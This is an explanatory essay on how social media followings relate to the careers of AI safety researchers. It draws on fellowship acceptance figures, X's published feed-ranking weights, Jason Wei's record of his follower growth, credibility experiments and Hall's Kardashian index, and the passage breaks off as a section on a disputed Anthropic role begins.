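# How social media followings affect the careers of AI safety researchers

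## What career capital is and where AI safety researchers are followed

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals that their makers never intended. Researchers work at AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes, and much of their conversation happens in public on X (Twitter until 2023) and a few specialist forums. Some have audiences of many thousands there, but many have none. Anyone choosing whom to hire, fund or invite can see a researcher's follower count, so people entering the field reasonably wonder whether they need a following. Evidence from AI safety itself is thin and mostly testimony. The strongest causal evidence comes from academic economics, which has different employers and hiring customs.

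Career capital is anything a person has built up that improves their later opportunities. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people who want their careers to do good, often uses the term. Its *How to get good at something useful* lists five components: skills, connections, credentials, character and runway (savings).

For a safety researcher, a skill might be training a small model by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and working out why it misbehaves. A connection might be someone at a lab who will answer their emails. Credentials are proof of skill that a stranger can check, such as a degree, a paper, a reference from a safety organisation or working code on GitHub, where programmers publish their projects. Character covers honesty and judgement, which a researcher can show by, for example, publishing an experiment that undercuts their own earlier result. Runway is the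 money that lets someone go six months without pay between a fellowship and a job.

The guide's example of a person entering AI safety doesn't involve an audience. Daniel Ziegler, a recent college graduate who could code, emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how to get into the field. He then spent six weeks with a housemate reading 20 to 30 papers on deep reinforcement learning and writing the main algorithms himself. He put the projects on GitHub and got a research engineering job on OpenAI's safety team. This is only one success story, and it dates from before Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, when far fewer people were writing such emails.

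In *Our new series on building skills* (2024), 80,000 Hours lists "building up a Twitter following" alongside going to conferences as a form of networking, and notes that both get much easier once a person has something useful to offer. That puts a following under connections. It can also work as a credential, since 80,000 Hours includes reputation and any other good signal in that category. A signal here is something observable from which an assessor infers a quality they cannot see directly. A follower count is a credential only to the extent that the assessor believes it reflects something worth having, and assessors differ on that.

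A social media following isn't a skill. Writing clearly is a skill that probably helps attract followers, but a researcher who loses their account and all its followers can still write clearly.

### Who decides

A fairly small number of organisations make the decisions that shape careers in AI safety. The frontier labs, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams. Non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which tests frontier models, also do safety research. Governments have set up institutes, notably the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities still admit doctoral students and appoint professors, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research as moving from universities to companies and non-profits that have more money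 and work faster. Transformer estimates that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

Grantmakers fund many of these. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. According to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, the grantmaker had spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI. The recipients included non-profits, universities and individual researchers.

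Fellowships train newcomers and, in practice, also screen them. The best known is MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood, among others, so the mentor judging an applicant often works for a possible employer. Some labs run their own fellowships. In earlier rounds of Anthropic's, 25 to 50 per cent of fellows received full-time job offers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

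The people on these different sides know one another. Transformer traced staff moving between METR, the labs, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, and found that most of the field lives in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, Dovetail, told the magazine that it is much easier to deal with someone he already knows than with a stranger from the internet whom he must first check. A following may add very little for somebody inside that circle. It could matter more to an outsider by making them a bit less of a stranger, but that is a guess about how people like Altair would react, and he wasn't talking about followers.

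### Applicants per place

MATS has released the most detailed numbers. According to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied in summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. In the second stage, a language model graded applications against rubrics, and the 804 people who passed could apply to particular mentors. The mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers. A mentor who might recognise a name from X therefore first sees applications after the first two stages have removed nearly two thirds of applicants.

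Offer rates also varied by track. About 6 per cent of the 1,683 people who chose the empirical track got an offer (107 people), compared with about 2 per cent of the 277 who chose compute infrastructure (6 people). Applicants could choose more than one track, so these groups overlap.

Acceptance rates at other programmes vary a good deal. Pivotal, a research fellowship that has sent alumni to the UK's AI Security Institute and DeepMind, says it accepts around 3 per cent of applicants and that similar programmes accept between 1 and 5 per cent. SPAR, which pairs applicants with mentors project by project, is easier to get into. Its *Advice for applying* reports that 13 per cent of those who applied to one or two projects found a place, compared with 33 per cent of those who applied to between six and ten.

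| Programme | Share accepted | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2025 | 6.7% | about 15 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | about 17 |
| Pivotal, typical round | about 3% | about 33 |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 13–33% | 3 to 8 |

The summer 2025 row takes its 98 fellows from MATS's *Summer 2025* and its 1,454 completed applications from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. It counts fellows, while the 2026 row counts offers, so the two are not quite comparable. The programmes reported all of these figures themselves, and the odds of getting a permanent job at a lab or an institute may be quite different.

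A commenter on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, guessed under *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* that acceptance rates had stayed roughly level for about two years because programmes had grown along with demand. Pivotal, for example, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS only partly fits this pattern, since its places rose by a little under 30 per cent between summer 2024 and summer 2025 while applications rose by about half.

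Supervision seems to be the more persistent limit. MATS staff interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and, according to a summary in the EA Forum thread *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, traced the field's very selective hiring to a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise beginners. Those senior researchers also assess the applicants. At SPAR, the most popular project of autumn 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, which SPAR attributes to the appeal of well-known mentors and organisations. Someone with 249 applications to read will be tempted by shortcuts, such as looking at follower counts.

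### The platforms and what they display

X shows follower counts on profiles and the number of replies, reposts, likes and views on each post. Authors often announce a paper in a thread, a chain of linked short posts, which other people pass on by reposting or by quote-posting (reposting with a comment). LinkedIn is closer to a public CV. It lists jobs and degrees and shows a follower count, but it gives the exact number of a person's professional contacts only up to 500. Bluesky looks and works much like X, and also shows follower counts, likes and reposts.

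LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum score contributions with karma. LessWrong is a discussion site that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, and the Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot for technical work. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, each post shows its total, and each user accumulates a total of their own. Votes from users with high karma count for more. Karma therefore reflects what a forum's established readers thought of someone's contributions, and a person can accumulate a lot of it without having any subscribers.

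Membership of the Alignment Forum is a credential of sorts. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in, because new members must win the trust of existing ones. The site's advice, quoted by Transformer, is to write a lot of good alignment material and post it on LessWrong. How much this counts depends on who is evaluating the researcher. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written on LessWrong that some of the claims popular there lead established academics to think its users overconfident and ignorant. A computer science hiring committee might give high karma no weight at all.

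Some people post ideas on X that never reach the forums. The usual example is Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and whose writing drew many researchers into the field. In *Why is a significant amount of content by some rationality adjacent people*, a LessWrong user who avoids X and reads it through a mirror site complained about this and asked why nobody copied the posts across. The answers are a small, self-selected sample of forum users speaking for themselves or guessing about others. Several thought the two sites have different cultures, because LessWrong users expect a high ratio of substance to noise and much of what people post on X is joking or half-formed. One commenter said that material from X would need complete rewriting first, and found pasted threads annoying. Another said that their posts on X are mostly replies, written more to persuade onlookers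 or correct the record than to talk with the person they answer, and would make no sense elsewhere. A further suggestion was that people drift to whatever format takes the least effort because a full forum post feels exposed, with stricter moderation and harsher readers.

A reply to the EA Forum question *AI Twitter accounts to follow?* rated Twitter unusually good for trying out early ideas and building a network, but worse than a newsletter for keeping up with papers. Twitter is also fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety non-profit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins. However, Transformer reported that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind have tightened control since about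 2022 over what their staff publish and post.

### A following, a viral thread and public work

A researcher who says that Twitter got them a job could mean that they had a large audience, that one of their posts spread widely, or that an employer followed a link to their paper and liked it. Accounts of the subject tend not to distinguish these cases, though they lead to different advice.

A following is the group of people who have subscribed to someone's posts and will probably see at least some of their future ones. It can grow for reasons that have little to do with research.

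A thread goes viral when a larger account reposts it or the platform's feed shows it to people who don't follow the author. An author with 300 followers can write a viral thread and still have about 300 followers a month later. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter held that writers are generally poor at guessing which of their posts will take off. Another replied that someone who writes ten posts in a style that often spreads can count on one or two spreading, without knowing which. When Gleave spoke of clout depending on "how many Twitter likes you get", he was talking about this sort of attention, which attaches to a particular post or paper. Likes don't show how large the author's regular audience is or whether the paper is right.

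Public work is the papers, code, blog posts and forum posts that anyone can inspect, however many followers the author has. Ziegler's GitHub projects are an example. Fellowships repeatedly tell applicants to produce such work. MATS advises them to publish blog posts and share their findings to build a track record and earn strong references, and SPAR suggests that policy applicants start a blog. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, an EA Forum post, used a language model to help compare rejection letters from 20 organisations and found that publishing or otherwise working in public was among the most common recommendations. The post's reason is that if nobody can see the work, nobody can be sure the applicant has done any. An applicant who posts a careful replication of a published experiment on a blog with forty readers has fully followed this advice, unlike one who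 has 20,000 followers but only posts jokes about AI companies.

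## How a researcher gains followers

If a safety researcher with 300 followers posts a thread on X about a new paper, not all 300 will see it. X opens by default on its For You feed. Kumari explains in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that this feed selects and ranks posts for each user instead of listing the latest.

On 13 August 2026 X published much of the code behind this feed, including the settings it runs on. Two unofficial readings cover the code in detail and agree on the main numbers. Antipov (2026) is a Russian article titled *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is based on an AI-assisted reading of the code.

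### How a post reaches readers

When someone opens For You, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows, so the researcher's thread is a candidate for all 300 followers. The system picks the rest from accounts the person doesn't follow, by comparing posts with what the person has engaged with before.

A model then predicts how this particular reader would react to each candidate. It makes about sixty predictions per post, such as the chance that the reader will like it, reply to it or report it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest totals go forward. About 35 end up in the feed. These are some of the weights that X published:

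| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quote-posting or sending it in a direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening an outside link in the post | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

In a made-up example, a reader has a 10 per cent chance of liking the thread, a 1 per cent chance of replying and a 0.5 per cent chance of copying its link. These add 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1 to the thread's score, for a total of 0.2. The same reader is twice as likely to like a joke about AI companies and just as likely to reply to it, but has only a 0.1 per cent chance of copying its link, so the joke scores 0.17 and ranks below the thread. If the reader also has a 0.1 per cent chance of tapping "not interested" on the thread,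 the thread's score drops by 0.043 to 0.157, and it ranks below the joke.

People often misread the weights as points for actions that have already happened. Social Media Today's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), for example, lists them as points per action. After the code came out, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and on 14 August X added a note to correct it. According to Antipov, X explained in the note that the average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so the weight for reports must be large for them to matter.

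The weight for copying a link is probably the most interesting one for researchers, because people copy links to paste them elsewhere, such as in a lab's Slack channel or an email to a colleague. A post that readers are likely to share this way can outrank one they would only like. The weight for opening an outside link is small, so a post ranks only slightly higher if readers are likely to click through to the paper.

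404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that the feed once favoured replies but said that this "is no longer true". Replies have ten times the weight of likes, but this may only make up for people replying to posts less often than they like them.

### Beyond the first 300

The system adjusts the scores before it fills the feed, and several of the adjustments affect small accounts. It multiplies the score of any post from an account that the reader doesn't follow by 0.75. It also reduces the score of an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5 per cent, and the scores of later posts eventually to 25 per cent, so an author who posts eight times in a morning gains less from each extra post. If several posts from one conversation qualify, the system keeps only the highest-scoring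 one. A ten-post thread therefore gets one place, which probably depends on the opening post, since most people see that first.

X can lift a post to around the 15th or 16th place in a reader's feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and X has shown the post fewer than 1,000 times in its first 24 hours. It does this for only one post per feed, and Antipov notes that some of the settings depend on which experimental group a user is in, so a researcher with 300 followers can benefit but cannot count on it.

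A larger account can spread the thread much further by sharing it. If someone with 20,000 followers reposts the thread, it becomes a candidate for those followers' feeds, though with the same 0.75 multiplier as a stranger's post. A quote-post is a new post by the person quoting, so its reach depends on how readers react to the comment as well as to the thread. Replies can also bring the thread to the followers of people who reply.

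Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a reaction to a post mainly affects what the feed recommends to people who behave in similar ways. A thread that alignment researchers like will therefore probably reach more people who read alignment research. This may suit a junior researcher who would rather have a hundred relevant readers than ten thousand random ones.

When one of those readers follows the author, X stops applying the 0.75 multiplier to the author's original posts in that reader's feed. X also applies 26 fewer visibility checks to accounts the reader follows, so followers may still see a post that a spam filter has wrongly hidden from strangers. If the author follows the reader back, the weight on a predicted reply to the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20, which favours posts that are likely to start a conversation between the two. In July 2026, X also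 began giving more prominence to replies from people the reader follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

People may also keep following a researcher after the circumstances that led them to do so have changed. In an experiment on the political effects of X's feed, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), switching people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect on whom they followed. Because the study was about politics, the result may not hold for people who follow researchers.

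None of the weights measures whether a paper is right. In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* reported a Stanford-led study that found the feed wrongly counts outrage as interest. An alarming claim about an AI model could score well on replies for the same reason.

The weights also go out of date. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the first ranking code Twitter released, in 2023, highly redacted and incomplete. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms change their weights often. It found no sign that the formula at the time used predictions of how long a reader would pause on a post, but the August 2026 formula includes predicted viewing time, at 0.004 per second. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced new models for predicting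 reading time, including one for finding posts that people will read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. This could help detailed paper threads, but X hasn't confirmed any such effect or said how much the new models will count relative to likes and replies, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*.

### Jason Wei's log

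The code describes how X ranks posts, but it doesn't show how many followers a researcher gains from them. Jason Wei, an AI researcher who worked at Google and then joined OpenAI, kept an unusually careful record of his own follower growth. *Some observations from tracking Twitter* describes how he grew his account from 378 followers on 20 February 2022 to 23.6k on 7 May 2023. Wei isn't a safety researcher, and the log covers only one account, under ranking rules that X has since changed.

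Wei recorded his follower count before each substantial post and again 24 hours later, along with the number of likes. He logged 83 posts, roughly one every five days, and left out spontaneous replies and quote-posts. Of the roughly 23k followers he gained, 12.5k arrived within 24 hours of a logged post. His ten best posts brought in 8.1k of those, or about a third of his whole following. The other 73 brought in about 4.4k, an average of around 60 each.

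The two posts that gained him the most followers were both job news. The one announcing that he had joined OpenAI brought 3.5k followers in a day, and the one about becoming a Research Scientist at Google brought about 1.2k. Together they account for a fifth of the followers he gained over more than fourteen months.

Likes were a poor guide to followers. Wei compared the two for six of his posts:

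| Post | New followers | Likes | New followers per like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining OpenAI | 3.5k | 3.3k | 1.06 |
| Becoming a Research Scientist | 1.3k | 1.7k | 0.76 |
| New year's resolution for 2023 | 412 | 631 | 0.65 |
| Chinese proverbs in AI | 289 | 2.2k | 0.13 |
| Joke about Mountain View | 64 | 904 | 0.07 |
| Meme about prompting | 85 | 1.2k | 0.07 |

(Wei gives 1.2k followers for the Google post in his text and 1.3k in his table.)

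Wei's OpenAI announcement gained more followers than likes. His meme about prompting got more than a third as many likes but brought only 85 followers. His personal posts gained many followers per like, while his jokes and memes could spread widely without persuading many people to follow him. This may be because a reader can enjoy a joke without wanting anything more from its author, whereas news about a person gives the reader a reason to expect something interesting from that person later.

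Wei also tried to forecast how each post would do, but his guesses correlated only slightly with the results. This fits the LessWrong commenter's view that writers are bad at predicting which posts will take off. Wei suspects that he sometimes guessed low to avoid disappointment.

### Does growth compound?

In theory, having more followers should help a researcher gain still more, because more people might see, repost and reply to each new post. If this effect were strong, researchers who started posting early would pull further ahead of those who started late.

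Wei found some compounding, but not much. When he had four times as many followers, he didn't get four times as many likes per post. This comparison covers only his ordinary posts, because he left out the few with more than 1,000 likes or new followers to keep the plots readable.

The clearest change was in when new followers arrived. Wei compared an early stretch of the log with a late one:

| New followers | Early stretch (from 378 to 6.9k) | Late stretch (from 16.1k to 23.5k) |
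|---|---|---|
| Within a day of a logged post | 3.9k (59%) | 2.9k (39%) |
| At other times | 2.7k (41%) | 4.5k (61%) |
| Total | 6.6k | 7.4k |

Once his account was larger, he gained more followers than before on days when he hadn't posted anything substantial. His audience may have attracted them by mentioning him, replying to him or continuing to share his older posts.

But Wei's job may have contributed too. His OpenAI announcement brought in 3.5k followers, more than all his posts in the later stretch combined, so he must have made it before he reached 16.1k followers. Everyone who followed him in that later stretch did so after he had publicly joined one of the best-known AI companies in the world, and some may have looked him up for that reason. His data can't separate the effect of a bigger following from the effect of a more prominent job.

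### Jobs bring followers

The same difficulty arises whenever someone compares successful researchers with less successful ones. Safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind might well have larger followings than independent researchers. Wei's log shows how getting a job at one of those companies could bring followers, so the difference wouldn't establish that a following helps people get hired there.

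In a hypothetical example, 200 researchers each have 500 followers. A lab hires 20 of them based on a work test, without looking at X. Each of the 20 announces the job and gains 1,000 followers, far fewer than Wei did. A month later, the 20 hires have three times as many followers as the other researchers, even though followings had no influence on who was hired.

Researchers may keep gaining followers after announcing that they have joined a lab, if they work on models that many people are curious about or if colleagues with large accounts repost their threads. But Transformer reported that companies have tightened control over what staff post, and researchers who can't discuss their work may gain followers more slowly.

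Good research can also bring a researcher both followers and job offers. Jason Wei was lead author on a widely read 2022 paper about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A paper like that draws readers to its author's account and impresses employers. Someone who wrote it but never opened an account on X might have received much the same job offers.

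Wei's following could still have helped his career. He had thousands of followers before he joined OpenAI, and he says that people in AI use Twitter to hear about jobs and meet collaborators. But his log doesn't record how OpenAI came to hire him, or whether anyone there had noticed his posts.

Follower counts from before a researcher applied for a job would be more useful than current counts, which can include people who followed because of that job. Even the earlier counts don't separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the papers that attracted it, so economists have tested amplification by randomly choosing whose work to amplify.

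## What a follower count says about a researcher's standing

Someone deciding whether to reply to an unfamiliar researcher may look them up on X and see 400 followers, or 12,000. The number is hard to interpret, and there is almost no research on how people in AI safety use it when judging a researcher. The evidence comes from experiments in communication and marketing and from a half-joking paper about genome scientists, and the theory comes from economics.

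### When a count is informative

An assessor can learn something from a signal only if good candidates can get it more easily than others. In the standard example in economics, a degree can be a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to finish.

Suppose a strong researcher needs 100 hours of posting to build a following of 5,000, because their experiments give them plenty to say, while a weaker one needs 400 hours. If the career benefits are worth 200 hours of work to each of them, only the strong researcher will bother, and an assessor can take the following as a sign of quality. But if assessors come to rely on followings so much that the benefits are worth 500 hours, the weaker researcher will build one too, and the count will no longer distinguish them.

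Real cases are less tidy, since many strong researchers don't post at all. A large following then only shifts the odds. Imagine 100 applicants, 20 of them strong, and suppose that 30 per cent of the strong ones (six people) have a large following. How much this helps an assessor depends on how many of the other 80 have one:

| Weaker applicants with a large following | Strong applicants among those with a large following | Strong applicants among the rest |
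|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |
| 20% | 6 of 22 (27%) | 14 of 78 (18%) |
| 30% | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |

These figures are invented, but two of their patterns hold more widely. A large following becomes weaker evidence that an applicant is strong as more of the weaker applicants have one, and by the bottom row it is no evidence at all. In every row, 14 of the 20 strong applicants have a small following, so an assessor who skips those people loses most of the good candidates. A small count is much weaker evidence against someone than a large count is in their favour, at least while large followings are rare.

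Good researchers probably find it somewhat easier to attract followers, since they have more results to post and colleagues who will repost them. It is unclear how much easier, because some people are much better at writing threads than at research.

### What weakens the signal

A researcher who comments on product launches and company politics can attract many followers who would never read a paper on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Such an audience can be valuable even if it doesn't reflect the quality of the researcher's work. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), OpenAI bought TBPN, a media network with an audience of AI insiders, for a rumoured price in the low hundreds of millions. Wei's log shows that his jokes brought in few followers per like, which suggests that posts unrelated to research inflate follower counts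 less than they inflate likes. Still, someone who posts jokes every day for years will accumulate followers.

News of Wei's job at a famous employer brought him many of his followers, so an assessor who is impressed by both his employer and his following is partly counting the same fact twice.

A follower count also depends on when someone joined. Axios notes that AI researchers were already an influential part of Twitter long before Musk bought it, and that his purchase closed only a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers who were already well known there at the end of 2022 were easy to find when public interest in AI took off, unlike a student who opened an account in 2026. Even at a steady pace, someone who gains 300 followers a year for ten years has 3,000, three times as many as a newcomer who gained 1,000 in their first year and is growing more than three times as fast.

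People can also buy followers, and the price is the same for a good researcher as for a bad one, so a bought following doesn't signal quality. Automated accounts can distort other counts just as easily. Digg, a site where users vote on news stories, opened a new version to the public in January 2026 and closed it two months later. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, its chief executive at the time admitted that bots had made the site's votes and comments untrustworthy.

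An account with 15,000 followers whose posts get two likes each may have bought followers, or it may be an old account whose owner now rarely uses the platform. Automated accounts also follow real people to seem genuine, so having some of them as followers isn't evidence of cheating.

### Experiments on credibility

Communication researchers have used made-up profiles to test what strangers infer from follower counts. In *A social network as information*, Westerman, Spence and Van Der Heide (2012) showed each participant one of six mock Twitter pages. The pages varied in their number of followers and in the gap between that number and the number of accounts the owner followed. Participants then rated the owner's credibility.

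Participants in the experiment rated page owners as less expert and less trustworthy when the page had either very few or very many connections. They rated owners as more competent when the number of people following the page was close to the number the page followed. It is somewhat unclear which number produced the first effect. According to the paper's abstract, it was the number of people following the page, but according to its published highlights, it was the number the page followed. Either way, the experiment is a poor basis for the idea that every extra thousand followers makes a person look more expert.

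Later experiments have mostly studied other cues, such as likes, comments and expert labels. Their results are usually expressed as an effect size called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Preliminary pooled results from 18 experiments, with 14,188 participants between them, show how much each kind of cue raised the credibility of social media content:

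| Kind of cue | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval | Chance that someone who saw the cue gives a higher rating than someone who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of who is speaking, such as an expert or official source | 0.41 | 0.28 to 0.54 | about 61% |
| Signs of how others react, such as likes and comments | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.27 | about 55% |

(The last column is a conversion that assumes ratings follow a bell curve. With no effect at all, it would be 50 per cent.)

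A follower count belongs in the second row, where the effects are small. That row is only indirect evidence, because it combines several cues and hardly any of the experiments varied follower counts. The effect was 0.43 among students and 0.21 among other participants. Effects were also smaller by roughly 0.02 for each later year of publication. People may have grown warier of numbers that bots can inflate, though publication year explained only about 12 per cent of the variation between studies.

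In an experiment reported in *Scientists in the Public Spotlight* (Nowak, 2025), a dissertation from the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, 306 participants judged the social media accounts of real and fictitious scientists, both women and men, some of whom had an academic title in their user name. Participants thought that scientists with a title had more expertise, especially when they didn't recognise the person. The title made no significant difference to how honest or well-meaning the scientist seemed.

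Nowak also ran an experiment in which 200 people watched short videos presenting scientific information. The number of likes on a video didn't change how credible viewers found it. They judged credibility by whether they knew the source, its reputation and how much they trusted their own knowledge of the subject.

Marketing researchers have studied follower counts more directly, but their interest is in selling products. Across 39 advertising experiments with 13,766 participants, online personalities with more than a million followers were relatively persuasive compared with traditional celebrities, while those with fewer than 10,000 were less persuasive. Few safety researchers have close to a million followers. *(How) Does the Number of Followers Impact the Success of Influencer Marketing?* (2025) tries to explain why previous studies disagreed about whether larger followings work better.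 It proposes that people feel closer to someone with a small following and more distant from someone with a large one, and that either can help depending on the message.

The participants in these studies were mostly judging strangers on subjects they couldn't easily check, and none was choosing a colleague. A research lead at Redwood can open a candidate's paper and see whether the experiment supports the conclusion, so a follower count should matter less to them than to the participants. It might matter more to a journalist, donor or government official who needs an AI safety expert quickly and can't assess the paper. Newcomers who know the field mainly through X may likewise assume that the people they see most often are its senior researchers, when some of them just post frequently.

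### The Kardashian index

Neil Hall, a genome scientist at the University of Liverpool, complained in *The Kardashian index* (2014) that some scientists in his field pass for leaders because they are well known online, without having published much of importance. He described a discussion in which someone proposed inviting a speaker to a meeting because the speaker would tweet about it and more people would come.

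Hall's remedy, offered half in jest, was to compare a scientist's Twitter following with the following that their citations would predict. He named the measure after Kim Kardashian, whom he considered famous for being famous:

**K-index = actual followers ÷ expected followers**

**Expected followers = 43.3 × C^0.32**, where C is the scientist's total number of citations

Hall suggested that a score above 5 marks a "Science Kardashian", for whom "it's time to get off Twitter and write those papers". He took a very low score to mean that the scientific community undervalues the person.

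The exponent of 0.32 makes expected followers rise slowly. Ten times as many citations predict only about twice as many followers:

| Citations | Expected followers | Followers at which the index reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 90 | about 450 |
| 100 | about 190 | about 950 |
| 1,000 | about 395 | about 1,970 |
| 10,000 | about 825 | about 4,130 |
| 100,000 | about 1,720 | about 8,620 |

The formula predicts about 395 followers for a safety researcher with 1,000 citations. If that researcher has 20,000 followers, the index is 20,000 divided by 395, or roughly 51, which is about ten times Hall's threshold.

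The index supports few conclusions about this researcher. To lower it to 5 while keeping all 20,000 followers, they would need about 1.4 million citations, which almost no scientist in any field has reached. Hall fitted his formula to scientists in his own area who were on Twitter in 2014. AI attracts far more public attention now than genomics did then, so a formula fitted to AI researchers would probably predict much larger followings.

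The formula was weak even for its original purpose. Hall based it on 40 scientists, whom he picked by hand in what he called a "randomish" way. He admitted that his database search might have missed citations for people with common names. He tried to choose scientists who had been on Twitter for some time, which reduces the early-arrival problem, and left out people who had worked on the biggest genome papers because their citations would have distorted the results. He had meant to collect more data but found it too slow, and he wrote that the analysis lacked statistical rigour.

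Hall did make one serious point, about women. Of the 14 in his sample, 11 had fewer followers than his formula predicted and only one had a very inflated following. He said this was consistent with scientists ignoring women, with women promoting themselves less, or with both. Fourteen people are too few to settle the matter, but assessors who rely on followings may undervalue women. Nowak's participants generally rated women scientists higher for expertise than men, so any disadvantage might come from women gaining fewer followers, not from readers judging their accounts more harshly.

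Many scientists disliked the joke. In Smithsonian Magazine's *When Scientists, Social Media, and the Kardashians Collide*, the molecular biologist Buddhini Samarasinghe argued that it was funny only to senior professors with many papers and few followers, and that it belittled people who work hard to explain science to the public. The anthropologist Kate Clancy objected that it mocked those with less power. Mick Watson criticized the other half of the formula, pointing out that the number of citations "is not a measure of quality".

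The arithmetic supports the complaint about power. The formula predicts about 113 followers for a student with 20 citations, so a student with 600 followers has an index of 5.3 and counts as a Science Kardashian. Yet 600 followers is a modest audience, and the student's papers may be too new to have many citations.

Readers who replied to the article in Genome Biology's *Archived Comments for* (2014) were more divided. Madhu Singh of the University of Iowa thought social media fame was harmless unless scientists' peers used it in decisions about hiring, promotion, funding or publication, which is why Hall's story about the speaker troubled Singh. Wolfgang Huber of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory sympathised with Hall but said a scientist's value to the community is subtler than a citation count. Mihai Pop of the University of Maryland, a former co-worker of Hall's, conceded there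 was "a grain of truth" in the charge of unfairness to young scientists, but said training and experience should count.

Pop's point is harder to apply to AI safety, where much of the work is new and some of the best-known writing has appeared on forums that citation databases may not cover. A researcher whose main contribution is a series of Alignment Forum posts could have very few citations, a moderately large following among careful readers of those posts, and a very poor K-index. That researcher's following may well be a better guide to their standing than their citations.

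### Directories of AI accounts

Some websites now publish rankings based on followings. Digg relaunched in 2026 as an aggregator of AI news. Engadget reports that the site tracks 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, whom it found by looking at who follows whom on X. Sam Altman of OpenAI ranks first. The list also includes Musk, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and AI pioneer Yann LeCun.

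Unlike a plain follower count, a ranking based on a social graph can give more weight to follows from people already on the list. If one researcher has 20,000 followers, 15 of them on the list, and another has 900, 120 of them on the list, this ranking would probably put the second well ahead. It would also be harder to cheat, since buying 10,000 fake followers would not add any listed ones.

Such a ranking would still reward people for being known to a particular circle. Digg's circle includes investors and media figures as well as researchers, and Altman and Musk are executives whose high rankings don't depend on their research. A good alignment researcher unknown to the listed people would not appear. People who joined X early or work at a prominent lab would also have had more chances to be noticed by that circle.

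Favikon, a company that ranks online creators, uses a looser standard. Freeman (2026) says that its *Top 20 AI Experts in the US in 2026* ranks people by their reach and engagement across social platforms. Freeman designs partnerships and events at Favikon, and the page is part of the company's marketing. The "experts" are people with large, responsive audiences for posts about AI. Some may also be experts in the ordinary sense, but the ranking doesn't measure expertise.

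Someone who makes the list can put "top 20 AI expert" in their profile without saying how the list was made, and readers will see a claim about expertise rather than reach. An academic title makes a similar claim, except that a university examined the person before awarding it. Nowak's results suggest that readers would give such a label most weight when they had never heard of the person. Nobody seems to have tested whether assessors in AI safety pay attention to these directories, and anyone who can find a researcher's papers has little reason to.

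### A disputed Anthropic role

A famous employer's name in a profile can have the same effect as a title, and it is easy to add. In 2026, someone who used to select participants for LASR Labs, a safety research programme, wrote on LessWrong that AI safety programmes had become known as a route into prestigious research jobs. As examples, they linked to two guides by the same author, who was active on X. One was a widely read article on how to get into a frontier lab, and the other was about fellowships.

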